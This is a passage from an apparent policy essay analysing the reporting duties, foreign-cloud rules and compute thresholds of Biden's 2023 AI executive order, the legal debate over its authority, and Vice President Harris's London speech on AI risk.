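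The survey power had an even more routine history. The Bureau of Industry and Security surveys industries and technologies that matter to defense, often at the request of the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA. Most of these surveys cover employment, finances, supply chains, production and research, and they help officials notice when the country is losing the ability to manufacture something. According to the Federal Register, the bureau planned to collect the AI reports under its existing paperwork approval for such surveys. It also put the proposed AI rule in the part of its regulations that already covered these surveys.

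The AI reports still differed from the usual surveys. Companies would have had to report every quarter, under a new section of the bureau's regulations headed "Special requirements for on-going reporting". Most surveys deal with whether an industry can make enough of something, but the government also wanted to know whether AI companies' products could help terrorists or copy themselves. The bureau had sometimes added a few non-standard questions to its surveys, but in the AI reports such questions were central.

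### The cyber emergency and foreign cloud customers

The rest of section 4.2 deals with foreigners who rent American computing power and is based on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That law does require a national emergency, and Biden relied on the one Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks.

In his letter to the Speaker of the House, Biden said he was taking additional steps to deal with that emergency and with "developments in associated technologies". AI appears in the letter only as something foreigners might train on rented American computers and use for cyberattacks. In the White House's text, he gave the commerce secretary all the president's powers under IEEPA, but only for the rules on foreign customers and the companies that serve them.

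The order told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report whenever a foreign person used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. The rules would also bar cloud companies from doing business through foreign resellers, which rent American computing power and rent it to others, unless the resellers made similar reports and checked who their customers were.

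If a laboratory in one foreign country trained a large model on American machines rented through a reseller in another, the reseller would have to verify the laboratory's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. The reseller would also report the training run to the American cloud company, which would pass the report to the Commerce Department.

Much of this plan was older than the warnings of 2023. On 19 January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The department asked for public comments that September and received 21, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Biden's order added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, and those additions may have been a response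 to the fears of 2023.

Presidents also attached new rules to the 2015 emergency so often over the following decade that it started to look like ordinary government. Obama amended his order in 2016, and Trump and Biden added to it in 2021 and 2023. In 2025 the White House sent Congress *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, which announced another order based on the same emergency.

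### What the Commerce Department carried out

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing the companies' answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm the national defense. The public therefore does not know whether any company reported a test for self-replication, or what officials did with the results.

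Three days later, the department published its proposed rule, which would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. A company with good enough security practices could get an exemption from the identity checks. The commerce secretary would decide the technical definition of a covered AI model later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the rule could end up covering every sufficiently large model.

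The secretary could also prohibit or restrict cloud accounts for particular foreigners with a record of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or for people in a country where many others did so. This was the closest either proposal came to forbidding anything. But the power came from Trump's 2021 order and was aimed at cyberattacks, so a foreign laboratory would not have lost its account just for training a dangerous model.

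Some commenters on the 2021 plan had doubted that identity checks would work, since hackers could get around them. Others feared that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the 2024 proposal by pointing out that other industries already had to verify their customers' identities. Alan Estevez, who led the bureau, said the rule "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice".

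On 11 September 2024, the department proposed to replace its survey of AI companies with regular reports. A company that expected in April to begin a large training run in September would have to email the Bureau of Industry and Security by 15 April. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and another seven days to answer any request for clarification. Companies would have to report each quarter, and one that no longer did such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

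The proposed questions went slightly further than Biden's order. Besides training plans, weights and red-team results, the bureau could ask for other information about a model's safety or risks to national security. Officials would often have learned about a training run months before it began, but the rule would not have given them the power to stop it.

The department gave four reasons for wanting the information. Makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would need advanced AI models, so officials had to know who was developing them. The models had to be reliable, because a mistake in a weapon could kill someone. They also had to be secure against hackers. Finally, the government had to prepare for the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists would use AI to develop weapons. The department mentioned red-team tests for self-replication as part of this last reason.

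Neither rule appears to have become final. The reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later, Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) shows the cloud rule was still unfinished in March 2025. The government had questioned AI companies at least once but had not finished setting up regular reporting.

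### Whether Biden had the power

Soon after Biden signed the order, Morrison Foerster predicted a debate about whether the DPA authorized him to compel companies to disclose information. Mehra later argued that it did not.

She first argues that the act is meant to make sure the country has enough of the goods it needs for defense. Presidents have used it to get minerals, fuel, vaccines and masks. AI was not in short supply, she writes, since the industry brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order. Biden wanted knowledge about AI, but she thinks the act is about tangible things.

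This describes Titles I and III well, but Title VII less well. The power to block foreign investments, which Mehra herself describes, does not produce any goods. Section 705 also lets officials study what an industry can do for the national defense, and they may need such a study before they know whether there is a shortage. The act's definition of critical infrastructure includes computer systems as well as physical ones.

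Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded. But the president can demand information only to carry out the act, so he has to show a connection to national defense. She cites Chamber of Commerce v. Reich, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Bill Clinton issued under a law on government purchasing. The court required a clear link, or "nexus", between the order and the law's purposes, and it was not enough that the order might do some good. In Mehra's view, Biden required the AI reports because of vague worries about bias, ethics and jobs, and the information would mainly help officials design future regulations.

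Her evidence about Biden's motives is weak. She quotes passages about discrimination, lost jobs and the labeling of AI content, but they come from the order's opening statement and general principles. Section 4.2 itself refers to "the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure", and three of the four dangers it lists for testing are biological weapons, attacks on software and self-replication. The DPA's definition of national defense also includes preparing for hazards to the civilian population, and a terrorist attack with a virus designed by AI would be such a hazard.

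Her point about future regulation is harder to answer. A single survey of AI companies looks like the bureau's earlier studies, but a permanent duty to report every quarter on the dangers of one's products looks more like the start of a regulatory system, which Congress had not created for AI. The department's four reasons provide the kind of link the appeals court wanted, but the department published them more than ten months after Biden signed the order. A skeptical judge might have suspected that officials chose the measure first and found the defense reasons afterward.

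Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in West Virginia v. EPA. Under this doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly said so. She argues that AI companies might have to hire specialists and delay their products, and that the 694 AI bills state legislators introduced in 2024 show the subject's political importance.

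The reporting duties were probably not important enough for this doctrine to apply. Mehra does not estimate the burden they imposed. The Commerce Department estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, and that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend an average of about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The department had a reason to make the burden look small, but even ten times as much work would be minor for companies that can afford to train the largest models. Companies also did not need to wait for permission before releasing a product. The state bills show that AI was a major political subject, but that alone does not mean that every rule about AI raises a major question.

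Mehra does not object to compelled disclosure in itself. She thinks courts would probably have let Trump require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to protect the country from foreign adversaries. She therefore disagrees with Biden largely about his reasons. Her argument also suggests that the law gives a president an incentive to describe the danger of AI as a foreign threat, even if he is more worried about human survival.

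No court appears to have ruled on the reporting duties before Trump revoked the order. Mehra, writing that month, could only predict how judges might respond. The courts probably would have allowed the first survey because it was so similar to what the bureau already did, but the permanent reports would have been more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

### How the definitions apply

The definitions give different verdicts, and the DPA reports do not always get the same verdict as the rules on foreign cloud customers:

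| What makes a measure extraordinary | Reports under the DPA | Cloud rules under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| The government breaks the normal rules | No | No |
| The government uses emergency law or security agencies on a new issue | Yes, though AI was only the latest industry to face a survey | Only for the reports on AI training |
| People at the time think it exceptional | Biden did, but the Commerce Department treated it as routine | Little sign of this |

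Biden did not break the rules in the Copenhagen School's sense, which is to set them aside openly. He claimed authority from Congress and maintained that he was following the rules, and the Commerce Department asked for public comments on both proposed regulations. If Mehra is right, Biden went beyond what the law allowed, but presidents often lose arguments about the meaning of a statute.

The DPA reports meet Floyd's definition of the exception because the Bureau of Industry and Security is a security agency and advanced AI was a new issue for it. But the first survey of any new industry would qualify for the same reason, so this does not show that officials thought AI was especially dangerous. The cloud rules used a true emergency law, but the government had been working on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services since at least 2021, so only the reports on AI training dealt with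 something new.

What people thought at the time is harder to establish, because both Biden and his officials had reasons to exaggerate. Biden wanted credit for the order and, according to Morrison Foerster, described it as a bigger step on AI safety than any other government had taken. The Commerce Department needed a description that would survive in court, and called the reports another industry survey. Mehra had no such reason to exaggerate, and thought Biden had overreached. But she made similar complaints about Biden's use of the DPA for baby formula and Trump's use of it to keep meat plants open. She objects to presidents stretching the act, whether or not the subject is a threat to survival.

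AI companies only had to answer questions, a lighter duty than that of drugmakers, who need the government's approval before they can sell a new medicine. The duty was unusual because of how it was imposed. Congress had not passed a law on AI, so the president imposed the duty himself through a defense law.

An extraordinary measure must also be a response to the threat, and the Commerce Department's reasons for the reporting duties are mixed. It wanted to know about models that could help make weapons or copy themselves, abilities that were among the dangers worrying the scientists, but it did not mention extinction. It also wanted to find out whether the government should "stimulate development of dual-use foundation models", whereas the signatories of the pause letter had asked governments to help stop companies from training the most powerful ones.

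## How limited the measure was: the compute thresholds

The reporting duties in section 4.2 applied only to very large AI models and computer clusters, which Biden defined using three computing thresholds. When he signed the order, no publicly known general-purpose model was large enough to be covered. How limited the measure was therefore depends on how high the thresholds were and how soon companies would reach them.

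### Why Biden counted computation

A model can't be tested before it exists, so if a government wants to hear about a dangerous model before a company trains it, the duty to report has to depend on something the company knows in advance. One such measure is training computation, usually called compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations performed while a model learns from its data. Companies calculate this number beforehand because large training runs are expensive.

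In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because its link to danger is indirect. Models trained with more compute generally make better predictions about their data. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. None of these links is perfect, and the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

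They still think compute is a useful measure. It is simple to calculate, and a company cannot easily reduce it without making its model worse. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing how a model works. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold mostly spares startups and universities.

### The three numbers

Until the commerce secretary set others, the White House text applied these thresholds:

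- **General models:** more than 10^26 operations in training (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
- **Biological models:** more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth as many, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA and proteins.
- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, from machines in a single data center connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second.

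These thresholds temporarily determined which models companies had to report, in place of the order's long definition of a dual-use foundation model. If a company trained a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations and it turned out to be extremely good at hacking, the model would fit the definition, but the company would not have to report it.

A rule of thumb shows how large 10^26 operations is. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computers perform about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. The total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under 10^26.

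This is just under 10^26, so the company would not have to report the model. Training on another trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26, and the company would then have to report it, even though the extra data would hardly change how dangerous the model was.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for general models. Real clusters never run at their theoretical maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, the job would take about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covers clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month.

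### How many chips make a cluster

The order counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how precise the numbers must be. Chips calculate much faster with rougher numbers, which take up fewer bits of memory. Nvidia's A100, for example, can perform 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but only 19.5 trillion with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The number of chips in a reportable cluster therefore depends on which speed officials use:

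| Type of number | A100 chips needed for 10^20 | H100 chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point | 5.1 million | 1.5 million |
| 16-bit floating-point | 321,000 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit integer | 160,000 | 51,000 |

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Its speed was about 1% below the threshold in 16-bit operations, but almost twice the threshold in 8-bit operations. The words "theoretical maximum" favor using the 8-bit figure, though a company could have argued that it trained its models with 16-bit numbers. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit matters much less for the thresholds on models, because a training run takes about the same number of operations either way.

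The order's definitions are also loose because they include any "mathematical operation or assignment", and an assignment can be as simple as storing a number. The rule of thumb counts only arithmetic, so a literal reading of the order would give a higher total.

The networking condition excluded computers too weakly connected to train a large model together. But a company with two data centers, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would not have had to report either, even if it used both to train the same model. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* treats training across many sites as a challenge to rules of this kind. The company would still have had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of where the machines were.

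The rules for foreign cloud customers left a bigger gap. Until the commerce secretary set other conditions, they covered a training run only if it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster above the third threshold. A foreign laboratory could avoid the rules by renting a cluster half as fast as the threshold and training for 58 days instead of 29.

The Commerce Department tried to fix some of these problems in its proposed reporting rule of September 2024. It kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, but raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. It also excluded sparsity, a shortcut that lets chipmakers advertise double the speed by skipping some calculations.

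### Where 10^26 came from

The order does not explain why the general threshold was 10^26, and *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) found no justification for the number in any policy that used it. The number had appeared three months before Biden signed the order, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), which discussed how a law might identify AI models that could seriously endanger public safety. Anderljung and colleagues thought nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, and they declined to recommend a definition. Their example of a simple definition was any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

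They also suggested exempting models below that number, so that small companies and academics would not have to worry about the rules. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone.

Their paper is a plausible source for the White House's number, but the drafters could have reached it independently. Training GPT-4 had probably taken a little over 10^25 operations, and 10^26 is the next power of ten.

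The research institute RAND may also have had a part in it. In September 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter accusing RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly section 4. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged that it assisted the White House, and a spokesperson later said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is openly hostile to the order and links it to "woke" safety standards. Even if RAND drafted much of section 4, that would not explain why anyone preferred 10^26 to 10^25.

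The drafters may have set the threshold at 10^26 because they believed that no current model had sufficiently dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues held this view of broadly capable models, and Heim and Koessler write that a regulator who chooses 10^26 should hold it too. If the drafters did, they were more worried about GPT-4's successors than about GPT-4. They might also have set the number high to avoid a fight with the industry, or because the leading companies had already promised to share information voluntarily.

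### Which models crossed the general threshold

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. OpenAI could have trained a model with four times as much compute as GPT-4 without having to report it. The pause letter's signatories had wanted to stop companies from training anything more powerful than GPT-4, so their threshold was considerably lower than Biden's.

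Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations probably seemed close in October 2023. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that matched GPT-4's compute when the model was released in March 2023 would have reached the threshold in the spring of 2024.

As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold. The first in Epoch AI's table is Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which xAI released in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. The threshold was therefore in force for almost fifteen months without any model above it becoming public.

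The threshold could still have applied to companies during that time, because they had to report planned training as well as finished models. xAI, for instance, must have planned Grok-3 while the order was in force. The company had never signed the voluntary commitments, so the order covered at least one important company that those commitments did not. Companies' reports to the government were confidential, so the public does not know what xAI reported, if anything.

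Later counts are less certain. Epoch AI's table, which runs to about the middle of 2025, lists 33 models above 10^25. Only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The table lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but Epoch AI inferred that figure from the model's test scores. On models whose compute Epoch AI knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5 could have crossed the 10^26 threshold too.

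Companies have become more secretive about compute, so any figure for 2026 is partly a guess. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected ten models above 10^26 training operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 81 such models by the end of 2028.

### The biological threshold

The lower threshold for biological models had an effect much sooner. According to Hooker, the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold of 10^23 operations by a factor of six. In June 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, which it said was trained with about 1.07 × 10^24 operations, roughly ten times the threshold. ESM3 can design new proteins, and its makers used it to create a fluorescent one unlike any known in nature.

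Neither model was clearly dangerous. Hooker writes that the models above the threshold did not seem to pose very different risks from earlier ones, and suggests that Biden may have set it too low. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether biological models should have a compute threshold at all. There is little research on whether their abilities grow predictably with compute, and for specialized tools the quality of the data matters much more.

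The biological threshold could also apply to many more organizations. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented chips. At that rate, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

The threshold for biological models was easy to avoid. It applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, and the order does not define "primarily". Hooker suggests that a developer could keep such data below half of the total, so that the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, would apply instead. She gives the example of Galactica-120B, a model trained on scientific text that can work with biological sequences but would probably not count as biological.

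Still, the lower threshold shows that officials were willing to ask about much smaller models when they had a particular danger in mind, in this case biological weapons. They set no special threshold for models that might evade human control, perhaps because nobody knew what kind of training data would identify such models.

### Whether compute is a good guide to danger

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her argument is that better data and training methods let developers get more out of the same compute, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. If this continues, models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations will eventually have the abilities that officials had expected only above that threshold.

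Anderljung and colleagues had already raised this problem when they suggested the number, and proposed that a threshold could fall over time according to a formula. Yudkowsky had also asked for a falling ceiling on compute. Biden's threshold stayed the same unless the commerce secretary changed it.

Efficiency is a weaker objection to compute thresholds if the goal is to find the most advanced models. Aya 23 came out about two years after BLOOM, so the comparison mostly shows that methods improved. The leading companies can use the same improvements and still spend more on compute than anyone else. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, and that new dangers will probably appear in them first. A high threshold can therefore give early warning of a new ability, though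 it will not stop smaller models from gaining it later.

Hooker's more serious point is that developers can improve a model after training without adding much to its training compute. They can let it reason at length before it answers, have it try many times and pick the best result, or connect it to a search engine. Hooker cites research by Davidson and colleagues, who estimated that some of these techniques improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A fivefold gain would have made GPT-4 perform like a model at Biden's threshold.

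In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected such gains to be limited. They thought a model was unlikely to advance several generations without more training, and suggested that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. Biden's threshold included no such margin. With one, it would have been about 10^25 operations, and GPT-4 would have been above it.

Epoch AI's later work supports both sides. For ordinary language models, it could usually estimate compute from test scores to within a factor of two or three, so the two were still closely related. But it did not use the method for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which rely heavily on lengthy reasoning after training, because the relationship might differ for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, called distillation,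 and may keep the smaller model below a legal threshold.

Some of the remaining objections are about how to count operations. Many models consist of several specialized parts, only some of which are active at a time, and the order does not specify whether to count the training of all of them. Developers also build on models that others have released. If one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25, it is unclear whether the second company has crossed the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more broadly that a rule about single models has the wrong target, because the dangers of AI increasingly come from whole systems of models, software and hardware.

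Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives companies another reason to use less compute, since they can avoid scrutiny by staying below it. This probably mattered little under Biden's order, because a company that could spend $70 million on a training run would hardly have accepted a worse model to avoid a few hundred hours of paperwork. The incentive would be stronger if companies needed a license to cross the threshold.

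Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked on several measures of risk, so they would always examine some models already in use. But a company could not be certain before training whether its model would rank that high, and that certainty is one of the main advantages of a fixed threshold.

The strongest defense of compute thresholds is that the law need not rely on them for much. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an initial filter. They think a company that crosses the threshold should have to test its model, and that the results should determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level and study the danger in detail only if it does. They also think that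 most AI rules, such as those against discrimination in hiring, should not depend on compute at all.

Biden's order mostly fits this description. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations led to questions from the government, so if the threshold caught a harmless model, the company would have lost some time answering them. Missing a dangerous model was the worse mistake, because the government might have heard nothing about one that fell slightly below the threshold. Hooker's criticisms therefore show that the filter would have missed some models, and more each year, but not that the government would have been better off without it.

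### Where the number reappeared

Lawmakers copied Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations even though no one had publicly justified it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the threshold as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". The Biden administration used it again in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025. According to Third Way, a Washington think tank, laws most often use compute to define the most advanced models.

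California's legislature used a threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a safety bill for models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, with the same compute threshold. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also settles one of the questions about counting by requiring developers to include the compute they use to modify an earlier model.

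New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set a combined threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which closed another gap critics had found in Biden's approach.

The European Union set the threshold in its AI Act at 10^25 operations, about half of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. By July 2024, no company had reported a model above the American threshold. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed the European one, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra probably had too. The EU also demands more from companies, which must test models above its threshold, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But a company can argue that its model is not dangerous despite being above the threshold, an option that Biden's order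 did not mention.

President Trump took a different approach in June 2026. Under his voluntary scheme, the government tests new models and gets early access to those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities, according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), calls this a sturdier foundation than Biden's. It measures the danger more directly, since a model's skill at hacking matters more than the amount of computation used to train it. But officials can't test a model until it exists, so this kind of threshold gives them less warning than a compute threshold.

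### How narrow the thresholds made the measure

In October 2023, the thresholds excluded every chatbot in public use. Hooker considers this a sign of precautionary policy, aimed at possible dangers from future models. The exclusion also fits the order's emphasis on risk. An official who thought that GPT-4 itself threatened human survival would not have exempted it. But the exemption is poor evidence that the White House rejected the pause letter's warning, because the letter's signatories had also exempted GPT-4.

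The general threshold would have covered more companies over time without another order from Biden, because models were growing and compute was getting cheaper. If the forecast of 81 models by the end of 2028 is right, a duty that started with a handful of companies would have become fairly ordinary in the AI business. The commerce secretary could have prevented this by raising the threshold. Epoch AI points out that governments with fixed thresholds will have to raise them or cope with many more models.

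Biden could also have started with a broader measure that added little burden on companies. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties should go with higher thresholds, because a mistake then burdens companies more. By that logic, the US duty, which was only to answer questions, could have had a lower threshold than the EU's, but its threshold was ten times higher. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have let the government demand the results of OpenAI's tests on GPT-4, which millions of people were already using, and the duty would still have applied to only a few of the world's richest companies.

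## Selective reframing, tested on Vice President Harris's London speech

The reporting duties in Biden's order were aimed at models more powerful than any chatbot then in public use. Two days after he signed it, Vice President Harris gave a speech in London about harm that AI was already doing. She agreed that AI could endanger the existence of humanity, then asked whether an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm isn't also facing an existential threat. Listeners disagreed about whether she was taking the scientists' warning seriously or replacing it with a different one.

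### Reframing, widening, rejection and desecuritization

Suppose engineers warn a mayor that a cracked dam could burst and flood the town. If she says the dam is sound, she rejects the warning. If she agrees and adds that the town's drinking water is making people ill, she widens it. If she talks only about vandals who might damage the dam, she selectively reframes the warning by keeping the flood but changing its cause. She also selectively reframes it if she says the flood has already come for a family facing eviction, because she is using "flood" to mean a different danger to different people.

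Widening a warning to include other dangers can gradually turn into reframing it. A mayor who lists twenty dangers and gives the dam half a sentence hasn't denied that the dam is dangerous, but it probably won't be repaired. So it helps to check whether a response still describes the original danger's cause and victims and gives it some priority.

Some critics came much closer than Harris did to rejecting the AI warnings. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of the journal Nature told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today", and called stories about existential risk fearmongering.

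Desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary politics, is different again. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) describes four ways this can happen:

- **Change through stabilization:** People stop treating particular issues as matters of security while the larger conflict continues, as in the Cold War détente between East and West.
- **Replacement:** One issue leaves the security agenda as another joins it. Turkey came to see Syria and Iran as less threatening while it grew more worried about northern Iraq.
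- **Rearticulation:** A political settlement deals with the grievance itself. Denmark and Germany settled their border dispute with a referendum in 1920 and later policies to protect minorities.
- **Silencing:** An issue drops out of discussion, and the people it affects lose out. After Sierra Leone's civil war, officials saw male former fighters as a security problem and funded programs for them, but classed women who had fought as victims or camp followers.

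Hansen warns that desecuritization loses its value as a concept if it covers everything that nobody calls a security issue. It requires an earlier securitization to undo. American officials had not treated extinction from AI as an emergency before November 2023, so Harris could have helped to prevent its securitization but had little to reverse.

### A speech fifty miles from the summit

Harris spoke for about 15 minutes at the US Embassy in London on 1 November. Around 250 guests from business, civil society, universities and other countries attended, including the former British prime minister Theresa May (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit opened the same day at Bletchley Park, fifty miles away, and Harris would attend its second day. The week before, Sunak had warned that in an extreme and unlikely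 case "humanity could lose control of AI completely", as ITPro Today reported.

Some British executives and lawmakers suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak. *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023) reported that Harris had also invited research groups to a private event at the embassy, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. A source in Britain's technology department said that the American announcements were not necessarily bad, but "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early". Anand Menon, who runs a British think tank, called the timing "insensitive" in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). A British official replied that the United States had told Britain months earlier about its main announcement, a new AI safety institute, and that the two governments had planned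 for the announcement to coincide with the summit.

Sunak told Harris that evening that her speech had been "incredibly significant". A host speaking in front of reporters would almost certainly praise a guest's speech, so his praise is poor evidence of what he thought of it.

These complaints were mostly about who would get the attention. Politico also saw a disagreement about substance, calling the speech a "gentle rebuke" to a summit focused on existential risk. In its report, reprinted in Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), White House officials made clear that Harris had included present harms on purpose. Her aides also said she wanted other countries, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. She therefore had a diplomatic reason to stress her differences with Sunak, whatever she believed about the risk of extinction.

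### From humanity to one patient

Harris began with the dangers of cyberattacks on a new scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions", according to the White House transcript. She said people call these threats existential "because, of course, they could endanger the very existence of humanity". She called them profound "without question" and said they required global action.

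This is much more direct than the answers Jean-Pierre and Kirby gave reporters in the spring, and it passes the test for acceptance. Someone who thought AI could never lead to extinction could not honestly have said it. The words "of course," which she added to her prepared text, make it hard to read her as only explaining why other people use the word. Her reasoning was thin, though, because a weapon that could kill millions could not necessarily end the species, and she did not explain how it might.

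She went on to "additional threats that also demand our action", which were already causing harm and which "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four cases and asked of each whether it was not existential for those it harmed:

- An older man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty AI algorithm.
- A woman's abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs.
- A young father goes to prison for something he did not do because of biased facial recognition.
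- AI-generated falsehoods spread until people around the world cannot tell fact from fiction, which endangers democracy.

Harris concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", which she defined as threats to humanity as a whole as well as to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people.

Her wording here suggests she was widening the warning. She called the present harms "additional", said they "also" demand action, and still included humanity among those at risk. But she said nothing about losing control of AI, which Sunak had just warned about. The catastrophes she described would come from people using AI as a weapon, and her other cases involved malicious people or systems that were faulty or biased. None involved an AI system that resists correction.

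Yudkowsky's article had combined loss of control with extinction. Biden's order included a version of loss of control but not extinction, while Harris mentioned extinction but not loss of control. She reframed Yudkowsky's warning by changing the cause of the danger. She did not reframe the May statement, because its signatories had not said how AI might cause extinction.

### "Existential to whom?"

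Half an hour before the speech, Harris's office sent reporters a background note from an unnamed White House official, which Bilbassy-Charters reproduced. The official wrote that many people in the debate wanted governments and companies to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats". The United States agreed these threats were profound, the official said, but Harris would use her visit to argue that other harms needed action too. She had "often asked: existential to whom?" The official explained that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity, while harms people suffer now "can feel existential to individuals".

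The note is good evidence that Harris meant to challenge how AI harms were prioritized. It is weaker evidence that she wanted to dismiss the risk of catastrophe, since the official wrote that governments "can and must" address both kinds of harm. The White House also told reporters that the risk to humanity was real, which it would have had no need to do if it wanted to dismiss extinction. Still, reporters could tell from the note which part of the speech the White House wanted them to treat as news.

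The official did not say when Harris had asked the question before, and she did not ask it in those words in London. But she had raised the concern behind it in May, when she warned in her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023) that AI could threaten safety, infringe civil rights and privacy, and erode faith in democracy. The extinction statement had not yet appeared, so she did not take up these subjects to distract people from it.

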